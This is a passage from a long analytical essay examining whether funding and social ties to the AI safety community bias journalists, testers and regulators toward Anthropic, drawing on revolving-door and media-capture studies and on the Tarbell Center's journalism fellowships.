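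These reasons don't cover everything, and there was enough here for a modest critical story. Both companies had made people keep the promise itself secret, which misleads the public most because nobody can tell that a former employee's silence has been paid for. McCandlish's description of the contracts was wrong in at least one case, and a former employee had said so openly, so a reporter had more to go on than Habryka's word. OpenAI's remedy was also broader at first, since it released most former staff from the promise altogether, while Anthropic's exception covered only safety.

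Nobody wrote the story, probably because Anthropic was much less famous than OpenAI in the summer of 2024. Social ties don't easily explain the lack of coverage, since plenty of technology reporters with no friends at Anthropic ignored the story too.

Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #72* is the closest thing to deference in this episode. He reprinted McCandlish's statement and judged that asking people to sign in return for severance was "reasonably normal, so long as those agreements can be disclosed". That was mild, given that he had opened the item with Habryka's report that non-disclosure agreements covered some of the promises. But he also warned that Anthropic might claim a criticism was not about safety, and two years later he was one of the harshest critics of the leaked bill.

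Piper's reporting shows that a journalist from this community will investigate a lab that presented itself as safety-minded. But OpenAI is Anthropic's rival, and by 2024 many people who worried about AI had already turned against it, so a critic could say that Piper lost few friends over the story. The evidence would be stronger if someone as close to Anthropic as Piper was to the AI safety world had exposed Anthropic's secrets in a national publication.

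### When "capture" is the lobbying argument

Some people in the AI safety community think accusations of capture are themselves a lobbying tactic, which one writer calls "reverse regulatory capture". Companies or investors who dislike a proposed rule say that a big company is behind it. This works best on people who already distrust big companies. They might otherwise have supported the rule, but they oppose it because they think they are resisting corporate power.

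The argument fits Sacks quite well. In August 2026, on the podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic for wanting only itself and the government to decide who could use very powerful AI. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending. Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", with models waiting for approval while China raced ahead, an objection that applies to almost any regulator, whoever proposed it.

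The article's author sided with Amodei. Large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would want to eat in them without those rules.

However, Sacks's interest in the outcome does not make him wrong. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly, a market controlled by a few firms. Whether this claim about Anthropic's finances is true does not depend on who makes it. The exemptions are only a partial answer, because they protect a start-up only while it is small. One that wants to compete with Anthropic's best models will eventually have to spend too much to qualify.

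The leaked bill is harder to reconcile with Sacks's claim that Anthropic wants strict rules that only it can easily meet, because safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft as too lenient. A lenient federal law that overrides state laws might still suit a large company very well, but that is closer to what the watchdogs fear than to what Sacks describes.

It makes sense to be equally sceptical of companies that want regulation and companies that don't, and to look at what each said before it had money at stake. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Its founders worried about AI long before they owned shares in the company. But in 2022 Dario Amodei said Anthropic should not race ahead of other developers or build bigger models than they did, and the company has since become one of the leaders of that race.

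### Favouring a subject or favouring a company

Ties to the AI safety community might affect what people pay attention to without affecting whom they trust. A reporter whose friends all worry about engineered pandemics will probably write more about biological weapons than about copyright or jobs, but she may still be as tough on Anthropic's weapons tests as on OpenAI's. Her choice of subject will give someone who reads only her work a distorted picture of AI, but she isn't deferring to a company.

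The reviews of the leaked bill fit this description. Hashim mainly asked whether the law could stop a dangerous model, while a labour lawyer might have started with a different question. Hashim's focus did not protect Anthropic from criticism.

Favouring a subject can still help a company indirectly. If Congress decides that catastrophe is the most important thing about AI, it will want to hear from the lab best known for talking about it. Hashim notes that Anthropic has long hoped its technical lead would earn it a part in policy discussions in Washington. Anthropic's critics in the community could help it get that part by keeping attention on catastrophic risk.

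One way to tell these explanations apart is to follow the same person's views over time. If an analyst wanted mandatory testing before she met anyone from Anthropic, her opinion did not come from that tie. If she then criticized Anthropic's failures less harshly after receiving a grant or a job offer, but was just as hard on OpenAI's as before, that would be evidence of deference.

Another test is to have two groups of equally expert security researchers review the same safety report, ideally with the company's name removed at first. One group would have worked at a lab or taken money from its investors, and the other would have done neither. If expertise explains the field's judgements, the two groups should roughly agree. If ties produce deference, the connected researchers should judge the report less harshly once they can see that it is Anthropic's.

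If the attention explanation is right, connected reporters would write more about catastrophic risk than other reporters do, but would treat Anthropic and its rivals alike within those stories. Testing this requires comparing articles on the same subject. If an article about Anthropic's weapons tests were compared with one about OpenAI's copyright lawsuits, any difference in treatment could come from the subject or the company.

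Claims that outsiders can't easily check would be the best test of deference, because community members have already criticised a bill that anyone can read and a contract that a former employee described.

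## What studies of other industries found about money, access and job moves

Tests like these compare many similar decisions, which are hard to find in an industry as young and small as AI. Economists have run versions of them on lobbyists, patent examiners, government lawyers and newspapers. Self-selection is a problem there too, and the better studies avoid it by using an event that ends a relationship but changes little else, or by comparing how the same person treats two companies.

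### Lobbyists who lose their senator

A former Senate aide who becomes a lobbyist could be worth hiring for her knowledge of Congress or for her friendship with the senator she worked for. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) separated the two by looking at what happened when the senator left office, since the senator then loses the power to vote on legislation while the lobbyist still knows just as much about Congress.

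The revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by an average of 24% when the senator left. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior. A summary of the research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), adds that the drop did not continue an earlier decline and that it also occurred in a small number of cases where senators left unexpectedly. These findings help rule out the possibility that clients were already drifting away because the senator's influence was fading. *“Revolving Door” Lobbyists* (2010), a column by the three economists on an early version of the work, put the loss at $177,000 a year and concluded that lobbyists earn more from "who they know" than from "what they know".

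The study measures only what clients paid. Clients may overrate a lobbyist's friendship with a senator, and the figures don't show whether the senator changed any votes. If an AI company hired a former official, the result would be a good reason to think it was paying partly for her contacts, but a much weaker reason to think her former colleagues were treating the company leniently.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

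Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention should get a patent. Many leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent lawyer can start on as much as $160,000. The law firm's name and address appear prominently on the cover sheet of the office's letters about an application, so the examiner always knows which possible employer she is dealing with.

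*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched just over a million patent decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners approved 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more applications from their future employers than from other firms, or 12.6% to 17.6% more patents. The lowest estimate adjusts for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications. Examiners also had little chance to pick out strong applications from a firm they liked, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist team.

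Tabakovic and Wollmann also found that examiners approved about five percentage points more applications from firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did. They made this comparison to test whether examiners had approved good work on its merits and later applied to the firms that impressed them. An examiner who wants to work in a particular part of Chicago will probably consider several firms there, so she may have a reason to favour them all.

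They also found that the favouritism was greater in years when firms were hiring many examiners and smaller in recessions. Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old college, where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed at the patent office were not. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that weaker inventions were getting through.

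It would be hard to explain all of this by shared expertise or honest admiration. But examiners who moved to law firms handled only 7% of the applications, and Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that they found no proof of deals. An unspoken understanding, or just a habit of being pleasant to people one may later work with, would produce the same results. Tabakovic and Wollmann also decline to recommend banning such moves, since the prospect of a better job later may attract good examiners and make them work harder.

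### Enforcement lawyers who were tougher

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, also leave for private firms. Critics expected them to go easy on companies before leaving. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) compares that expectation with another. If law firms want people who understand enforcement, an ambitious SEC lawyer should bring the toughest cases she can to show them her skill.

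Researchers traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers judged how tough each lawyer was by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher by all three measures. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical law firm, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had 28% higher damages, and were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. Ability could explain some of this, since good lawyers win big cases and also get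 good offers. But the pattern appeared only among those who went to specialist firms, and it remained after adjustments for education and experience.

The exceptions were lawyers based in Washington who later joined specialist firms, and those who joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. Both groups were softer by some of the measures. Their contacts inside the agency would have been worth the most to an employer.

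The study also looks only at what happened after the SEC filed a civil case. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have persuaded her superiors to drop the investigation before then, and the SEC does not publish the names of those it investigated but never charged. deHaan and colleagues tested for this indirectly by looking at cases with heavy press attention, which would have been hard to drop, and found no difference. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog that had criticised the SEC's job moves, accepted the results. But he told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that one study could never capture every effect of such moves on the agency.

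The two studies conflict less than they seem. Patent examiners were approving applications from their future employers, so leniency helped those firms directly. SEC lawyers usually went to firms that defended many different companies, and their extra toughness wasn't aimed at any one defendant. Employers could also see that toughness in court records and be impressed by it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise concludes that whether the revolving door is desirable can vary by agency.

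Tabakovic and Wollmann mention studies with mixed results. Two found that credit-rating analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later worked for, but the effect was modest, and one of the two also found that these analysts were more accurate overall. Research on bank examiners has tended not to find capture.

A tester at a government AI institute could be in either position. If she hopes to join Anthropic, she is judging a possible employer's product, like the patent examiner. But Anthropic employs people to find weaknesses in its models, and a tester who breaks through its safeguards has shown the skill it wants. Because finding technical faults demonstrates that skill, her ambition should make her tougher on them than on awkward matters such as a broken promise or a late report.

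Much less is known about moves from industry into government. In a smaller set of 195 observations, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes Kubic and Toynbee's research on SEC reviews of company accounts. They found that newly hired regulators were less likely to flag errors in some reviews, and suggested that a cooling-off period might help. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) called the research on SEC enforcement staff who leave for private practice inconclusive. They turned to the heads of the agency's divisions, who they thought might bring cultural biases with them. What critics say about Anthropic's friends is closer to this kind of bias than to the promise of a future job, but such bias is also harder to measure.

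### Reporters who depend on their sources

Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales argued in 2003 that financial reporters who get information from a company's managers feel an unspoken obligation to cover the company favourably in return.

*News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks* (Xu, 2024) tested whether reporters' ties to a corporate buyer affected how they covered its takeovers in *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* from 1997 to 2016. A reporter counted as tied to the buyer if they had a working relationship, if the reporter and the chief executive had attended the same college, or if they followed each other on Twitter. The study compared the number of negative words in articles about the same takeover by reporters with and without ties. Because the articles covered the same event, differences between deals could not explain differences in tone.

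Reporters with a working relationship used about 37% fewer negative words, and those with a college in common used about 20% fewer. For Twitter, the difference was 59%. Reporters with ties also quoted the chief executive more often, used fewer numbers and wrote more vaguely. Xu estimated that a tie influenced coverage about as much as spending $200,000 a month on advertising in a national newspaper.

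Companies may cultivate particular reporters, or reporters may seek out companies they already admire. To account for this, Xu used job changes among journalists. If a reporter who knows a company well happens to leave the newspaper shortly before a takeover, someone else has to write the story, for reasons unrelated to the takeover. Xu still found the bias when he relied on these job changes.

Xu found some evidence in share prices that the connected reporters' kinder articles did not simply reflect better knowledge. The buyer's shares rose more on the day a connected reporter's article appeared, but the extra gain had disappeared after 40 trading days. If the articles had contained real news about the value of the deal, the shares should have stayed up.

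Some of Xu's measures are crude. Two people who attended the same large university may never have met. He counted a "working relationship" when a reporter had written several exclusive stories about a company within a year, which is a reasonable sign of access but a poor sign of friendship. A count of negative words also misses an article that reports very damaging facts in mild language.

Access also has benefits. Li (2015), in *The Hidden Face of the Media*, examined 296,497 *Wall Street Journal* articles and found that those by experienced and reputable journalists were more informative about companies' future earnings. She attributed this partly to their access to management. A reporter may learn more from her source and also report it more favorably, so an editor who took every well-connected reporter off the subject would lose information as well as remove bias.

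Xu also found that connected journalists were 11% more likely to leave for a job outside journalism and 17% more likely to be hired in the industry they had ties to. He did not try to find out whether the journalists had been hoping for these jobs or had lost credibility with their editors. This makes it even harder for a reader judging an article about Anthropic to tell which tie mattered.

### Advertisers, lenders and governments

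Money can influence a newspaper even if the reporter has never met anyone at the company. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie and colleagues compared car manufacturers' advertising in American newspapers with coverage of their safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Recalls are an unusually good test of advertisers' influence because readers want to know about dangerous cars and manufacturers would prefer them not to. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more regularly with them over the previous two years.

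The researchers started with the recalls and then looked for articles, so they could count the recalls a newspaper didn't cover. But the advertising wasn't randomly assigned, and a manufacturer may advertise most where other things about the newspaper or its readers also affect coverage.

Banks that lend to newspapers seem to get similar treatment. *Media Capture by Banks*, by Durante, Fabiani and Peydró, found that leading European newspapers were more likely to cover their lenders' profits than their lenders' losses, and that this gap was larger than for other banks. A general preference for reporting bank profits would not explain that difference.

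*Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021) found that Hungary's government gave extra advertising to media companies connected to it, and that those companies went easy on it in their coverage of corruption. Szeidl and Szucs could rule out ordinary commercial reasons for the advertising by studying companies that gained or lost their connection when they changed owners. An earlier draft (2017) described a period when one investor with ties to the government controlled the favoured media. When his relationship with the government broke down, the favours stopped in both directions.

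The Hungarian case is convincing evidence of an exchange, because the coverage changed when the relationship ended. But a government that can direct public money to friendly owners has far more power over the press than Anthropic or Coefficient Giving has over any American newspaper. The case is therefore an example of how far capture can go and only weak evidence of what usually happens.

Charitable foundations are more like the funders in the AI world. For *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright conducted 74 interviews with journalists, foundation staff and others involved in non-profit international news. They found that foundation money drew journalists towards longer, explanatory articles on a few subjects that the most active foundations cared about, and gave them new tasks such as showing what effect their articles had,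 even though foundations did not generally try to dictate what they wrote.

Interviews cannot show what the journalists would have written without the grants, and people may not notice or admit being influenced. Still, the finding fits the distinction between favouring a subject and favouring a company. The advertising and lending studies are more worrying because they found newspapers protecting a particular company. Omidyar Network and the main donors to Coefficient Giving have had an interest in both a subject and a company.

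### Why disclosure may not correct for a conflict

The usual remedy is to tell readers about the tie and let them decide for themselves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore used jars of coins to test whether that works.

One group of volunteers, the estimators, saw jars of money briefly from a distance and guessed how much each held. They earned more for accurate guesses. Another group, the advisers, could look at each jar properly and then sent each estimator a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict.

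Advisers suggested about $20 on average when their conflict of interest was hidden, and about $24 when they knew the estimators had been told about it. Estimators who were told trusted the advice less, but they did not discount it enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and on average they earned less than estimators who were not told.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. An adviser may exaggerate because she expects the other person to discount what she says. She may also feel free to pursue her own interest because she has been honest about it. People who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest seldom know how much to correct for it, and the number they have just heard stays in their minds.

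The three researchers found the same pattern again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In later experiments with Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain also found that disclosure could make people trust an adviser less but follow the advice more, because refusing the advice now looked like an accusation. The pressure to comply weakened when people could decide in private or had time to change their minds.

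However, Sah and Loewenstein reported a more hopeful result in *Nothing to Declare* (2014). When advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it, because they wanted to be able to say they had none. Advisers in the original experiment had no such choice.

A journalist has more to lose from exaggerating than someone advising a stranger about a jar, because she has a reputation, writes for the same readers for years and works under an editor. She may also have taken the grant without expecting to write about Anthropic. These differences could easily remove the incentive to exaggerate. But a reader who learns from a note at the bottom of an article that the author's employer takes money from Coefficient Giving still doesn't know whether to discount the article by a tenth, a half or nothing. So it is probably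 better to give the story to a colleague without the tie, if there is one, than to rely on disclosing the tie.

### What carries over to AI labs

The motives in these studies should apply fairly well to people who test or report on AI. Testers, like patent examiners, may be able to earn much more at the companies they assess, and technology reporters need sources just as financial reporters do. Xu chose to study takeovers partly because it is hard to verify in advance whether two companies will be worth more together, and theory predicts more bias where readers can't check claims. Claims that an unreleased model is safe are, if anything, harder to check, so the studies give some reason to expect bias about those claims in particular.

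The patent and SEC studies give much less reason to expect that Anthropic would benefit more than its rivals. The patent examiners were lenient toward possible employers throughout an area. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and a tester who wants to work at a leading lab might be happy with either. If she behaved like the examiners, she would be lenient with both. This mechanism would favour Anthropic only if testers especially wanted to work there, perhaps because they share its stated purpose. That is plausible, but neither study tested anything like it.

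These methods are hard to apply to AI safety testing. A patent application is either granted or not, and the examiner's name is on the decision. A safety test may end in a long, partly secret report by a team whose members are not named. It is not obvious how to turn such a report into a number, or how an outsider would know that a tester had argued for softer wording.

There are also only a few leading labs, and Anthropic is the main example of a safety-focused one today. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare hundreds of law firms and allow for the peculiarities of each. If reporters treat Anthropic more gently than OpenAI, the reason could be Anthropic's ties, its products, its press office, or OpenAI's greater fame. Studying more articles about the same two companies does not help separate these explanations.

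Each lab also releases only a handful of major models a year, each different from the last. The patent office made over a million decisions under fairly stable rules, while the labs' voluntary commitments, the institutes' tests and the law have all changed within two years. The work is also not assigned at random. For example, an editor usually gives a story about Anthropic to the reporter who already knows the company.

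Some chance events might still be useful to researchers. FTX's collapse in November 2022 suddenly ended funding from a large donor, for reasons unrelated to its grantees' views on AI. A researcher could in principle check whether writers who lost that money then wrote differently about Anthropic, but few people were writing about Anthropic before ChatGPT, so there may be too few earlier articles to compare. Job changes among journalists are more promising. When a newspaper's best-connected AI reporter leaves, a researcher can compare the newspaper's coverage of the next few releases with its rivals' coverage, as Xu did with takeovers.

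### A worked example of measuring deference

A hypothetical researcher suspects that a newspaper favours a safety-focused lab over its rival. She finds 40 comparable lapses at each lab, such as late safety reports and broken promises, and one article about each lapse. She judges 24 of the articles about the rival to be critical (60%), compared with 18 of those about the safety-focused lab (45%).

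A gap of 15 percentage points sounds like deference. But if the newspaper had covered a different 40 lapses, or had happened to assign different reporters that week, the figures would have come out somewhat differently. The standard error measures how much a gap like this would typically vary through chance alone. For two percentages, one multiplies the share of critical articles by the share of uncritical ones, divides by the number of articles, adds the results for the two labs and takes the square root:

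√(0.60 × 0.40 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) = √(0.0060 + 0.0062) ≈ 0.11

The standard error is about 11 points. Researchers usually want a gap of nearly two standard errors (1.96) before they treat it as more than chance, which here means about 22 points. The observed gap is 15 points, so it doesn't show that the newspaper favours either lab. The true gap is likely to be within 22 points of that figure, which means the newspaper might favour the safety-focused lab by as much as 37 points or its rival by as much as seven. A newspaper that treated both labs identically would still produce a gap of at least 15 points, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

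It doesn't prove that the newspaper is fair, either. Suppose the true gap really is 15 points. A study with 40 articles per lab would detect it only about 27% of the time, so the researcher would probably miss real deference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, she needs the true gap to be about 2.8 standard errors wide: 1.96 to reach the usual threshold and another 0.84 as a margin for bad luck. The number of articles required for each lab is then:

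(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² = 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225 ≈ 170

With 170 articles per lab, the standard error falls to about 5.4 points. To detect a smaller bias, such as a gap between 50% and 45%, she would need over 1,500 articles per lab.

The figure of 170 assumes that each article is a separate piece of evidence. If the newspaper ran 10 articles about one broken promise, they would probably share a reporter, an editor and a point of view, and should count as little more than one. So the researcher needs roughly 170 separate lapses at each lab. She could pool several newspapers to get more articles, but their reporters would be covering the same events and reading one another's work.

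A researcher also has to decide which lapses are comparable, and more data will not settle that. For example, in the secret exit agreements of 2024, OpenAI threatened to take away departing employees' shares, while Anthropic offered extra pay. A milder article about Anthropic counts as deference if she treats these as the same lapse, but it is accurate if she thinks OpenAI's conduct was worse.

A few decisions like this can change the answer. Suppose a colleague reviews the 40 lapses at the safety-focused lab and says that six of them, all covered in uncritical articles, were too minor to include. Without those six, 18 of 34 articles are critical, or 53%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to seven even though the newspaper's coverage is the same.

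The researcher could reduce this problem by removing the labs' names from descriptions of the lapses and having people rate how serious each lapse was before they read any coverage. At least two people should rate each lapse separately, and she should publish how often they disagreed. Removing names will not always work, because anyone who follows AI would recognise the exit agreements from a one-line description. Raters who don't follow AI might not recognise them, but might also not know how serious a missing safety report is.

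She should also start from a list of lapses rather than from the articles, as Beattie and colleagues started from recalls, so that she also counts lapses the newspaper ignored. Car recalls are on public record, but nobody keeps an official list of AI labs' lapses, and the unofficial lists depend on whom their compilers know.

Suppose she overcomes all this and finds a clear gap of 15 points. That would show that the newspaper treats the two labs differently, but not that social ties are the reason. To test that, she would have to check whether the gap is wider among reporters with ties to the safety-focused lab than among reporters without them. An estimate of the difference between two gaps is less precise than an estimate of either gap alone. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the gaps, she would need about 340 articles in each of four groups, or roughly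 1,360 in all.

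## Has donor money changed what journalists report?

Philanthropists have begun paying for journalism about AI, and critics have focused on two organisations that fund it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit whose biggest backers include early investors in Anthropic, and Omidyar Network owns Anthropic shares. Both say the journalists they support are free to write what they like.

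### How the Tarbell Center works

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022 after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new charities. Its main programme pays journalists to work in other organisations' newsrooms. The Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* describes a 12-month fellowship that starts with 10 weeks of training, includes a week-long summit in the San Francisco Bay Area and ends with nine months at a news outlet. Fellows receive $60,000 to $80,000, or $90,000 to $110,000 if they have at least five years' experience.

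Bloomberg, *The Guardian*, NBC News, The Verge, The Information and the *Los Angeles Times* have hosted Tarbell fellows, and *Time* has had four. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, estimated in early 2025 that only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full-time. That number has surely grown since, but 16 fellows were a large addition to a field of that size.

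Tarbell also gives smaller grants for individual stories and pays senior writers to spend several months on AI. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that it began funding whole newsrooms and media ventures in October 2026 and pledged $10 million for this by the end of 2027. A year earlier, Tarbell had planned only a $500,000 pilot. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and that NPR is to receive a separate $250,000.

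Nearly all of Tarbell's money comes from two donors. Manifund, a website through which donors fund charities, lists about $26 million received by the centre since 2022 in its database of AI safety grants (*Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*). Coefficient Giving provided $23.1 million of this (89%) and Jaan Tallinn $2.1 million (8%). Fox News put Coefficient's total at just over $4.7 million, according to 凤凰网. The lower figure may leave out the most recent grants.

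Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round and gives to Tarbell in his own name. His link to the company is more direct than Coefficient's, though critics usually emphasise Coefficient.

The Tarbell Center has turned money away at least once. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former executive in Sam Bankman-Fried's business empire who had pleaded guilty to fraud. Tarbell announced this on its fundraising page and said it would accept no more money through Manifund. This shows that Tarbell cares how its funding looks, but the sum was only about a tenth of 1% of what it has received, whereas giving up Coefficient's money would force it to close most of its programmes.

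### What the firewall covers

Tarbell has two editorial firewalls, which are rules that funders have no say over what funded journalists write. One is between the donors and Tarbell, and the other is between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Editors at the host newsroom give fellows their assignments and check their work. People at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company confirmed this to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. The Verge treats its fellows largely as junior employees.

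A donor who wanted to soften a story about Anthropic would therefore have to persuade Tarbell to pressure the fellow, and the fellow would then have to get the softer version past an editor who works for someone else. Nobody has reported anything like this.

But the firewall only protects a story once someone is writing it, and by then Tarbell has already chosen the reporter. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", and that is probably sincere. But its advertisement asks for people who are "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" (AI that would radically change society), and it was posted on a forum for effective altruists. A good reporter who thinks transformative AI is mostly marketing is less likely to see the advertisement or to apply.

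If the host newsroom had been spending its own money, it might have picked someone else, or nobody. NBC News took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs, according to the Washington Examiner. A donor who pays for a reporter to cover AI while a newsroom is cutting staff has changed what the newsroom can cover, even if the donor never sees a draft.

The Tarbell Center is open about wanting to change which subjects get covered. Its fundraising page says that AI deserves at least as much urgency as climate change, and that every major newsroom should have a team that understands the risks AI could pose to society. The page lists journalists' scepticism about those risks as an obstacle. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) made an early $575,000 grant for the fellowship under a programme for growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. Manifund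 lists Tarbell in its database under "AI safety fieldbuilding".

In early 2025 a new Tarbell employee, writing in a personal capacity, criticised AI coverage and gave the example of articles that dismissed advanced AI as hype. A reader objected that scepticism was a valid position for a journalist. The employee agreed and said the post had overstated the point. The exchange suggests that Tarbell's staff start with a view on AI but can be persuaded not to enforce it.

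Donor money has very probably increased the amount of reporting on AI risk, which was its purpose. Scott, Bunce and Wright found much the same when they interviewed journalists about foundation-funded international news. The increase does not mean that the reporting is lenient towards Anthropic. The fundraising page argues that where there is no regulation, journalists can hold companies to their own safety policies, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the best known of these. Tarbell's call for grant applications, which Roush (2026) reproduced in *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*, asks for reporting that holds frontier AI companies accountable and tracks the influences on AI policy. A fellow who followed these priorities would spend a fair amount of time scrutinizing Anthropic.

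The firewall also doesn't cover a fellow's next job. Tarbell has paid for some fellows to stay at their host newsrooms for another 12 months, and 42% of those who completed the full-time fellowship have found journalism jobs at leading outlets. A fellow with a month left and no offer has a reason to keep Tarbell happy, but it is less clear what she would have to avoid writing. She would have little reason to think that criticising Anthropic would lose her the extension, since Hashim, a senior member of Tarbell's staff, wrote one of the harshest reviews of the AI bill that Anthropic drafted. She might more reasonably worry about writing that AI risk is overblown.

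Transformer has its own rules because Tarbell publishes it and there is no outside editor. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that funders neither choose nor review its stories. Staff may not own shares in companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly. Transformer promises to disclose the relationship whenever it writes about a funder. The policy does not mention companies in which a funder has invested, so on a strict reading an article about Anthropic needs no note about Tallinn or Moskovitz. It also says explicitly that Transformer will not disclose reporters' friendships.

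Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell in 2025 after several of its fellows had contacted him for articles. He said they had read the research, made fewer factual errors than other reporters and often asked about the research's limitations rather than giving him easy questions. Hobbhahn belongs to the community that Tarbell's donors come from, so he is a sympathetic source. But he praised the fellows for being tough on him, which is some evidence that they don't habitually defer to safety researchers.

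### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. Fortune (2025) separately reported on 10 October that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the three-person nonprofit Encode, had publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation during the debate over a California AI safety law. Calvin also said OpenAI was using its court battle with Elon Musk as a pretext.

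A Tarbell fellow wrote the NBC story. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns about the risks of AI and was also one of Tarbell's funders. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article. Tani first reported the complaint on 7 December, and OpenAI declined to comment to him.

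OpenAI was right that readers should have been told that one side of the dispute had helped pay the reporter covering it. NBC should have disclosed this from the start, even though the institute's $150,000 is only about 0.6% of what Tarbell has received. The omission does not make the story wrong, and OpenAI has not publicly identified an error in it.

Crosson made this point in his reply, calling it telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. He also said Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Coefficient Giving's communications director, Naina Bajekal, said the grantmaker had no involvement in coverage decisions and had every reason to believe Tarbell and its host newsrooms kept to proper editorial standards. Bajekal used to be executive editor of *Time*, one of those newsrooms.

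The case is weak evidence about Anthropic. The conflict of interest was between OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, which is not especially close to Anthropic and published an open letter in 2023 asking every lab, including Anthropic, to stop training more powerful models for six months. Critics could use the case against Anthropic if they found a Tarbell fellow who knew of similar legal threats by Anthropic and ignored them, but they have not pointed to one.

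Tani wrote that fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", some of them critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave no examples, so the claim is hard to check. But he had no obvious reason to flatter Tarbell. His employer, Semafor, had taken a Tarbell fellow earlier that year and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. He also advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view. He asked a leading thinker on media ethics about the fellowships, but the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

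The complaint to NBC did not settle how newsrooms should handle disclosure. In August 2026, Fox News reported that *Time* and The Verge were not telling readers that Tarbell funded some of their AI reporters (Briceno 2026, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*). Telling them may not have helped much, because people in the jar experiments were poor at correcting for a conflict of interest. But without disclosure, readers who wanted to compare funded articles with others would not know which ones were funded.

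### Jasmine Sun's essay on Anthropic

Omidyar Network has run Reporters in Residence, a programme for freelance journalists, since 2023. Omidyar Network (2026) announced the programme's largest group, of nine reporters, on 15 January 2026. Each reporter gets a stipend, travel expenses and access to Omidyar's staff and partners for six months, and keeps "full editorial control". The listing *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, on an effective altruism website, gives the value as $50,000, made up of $8,000 a month and $2,000 for travel.

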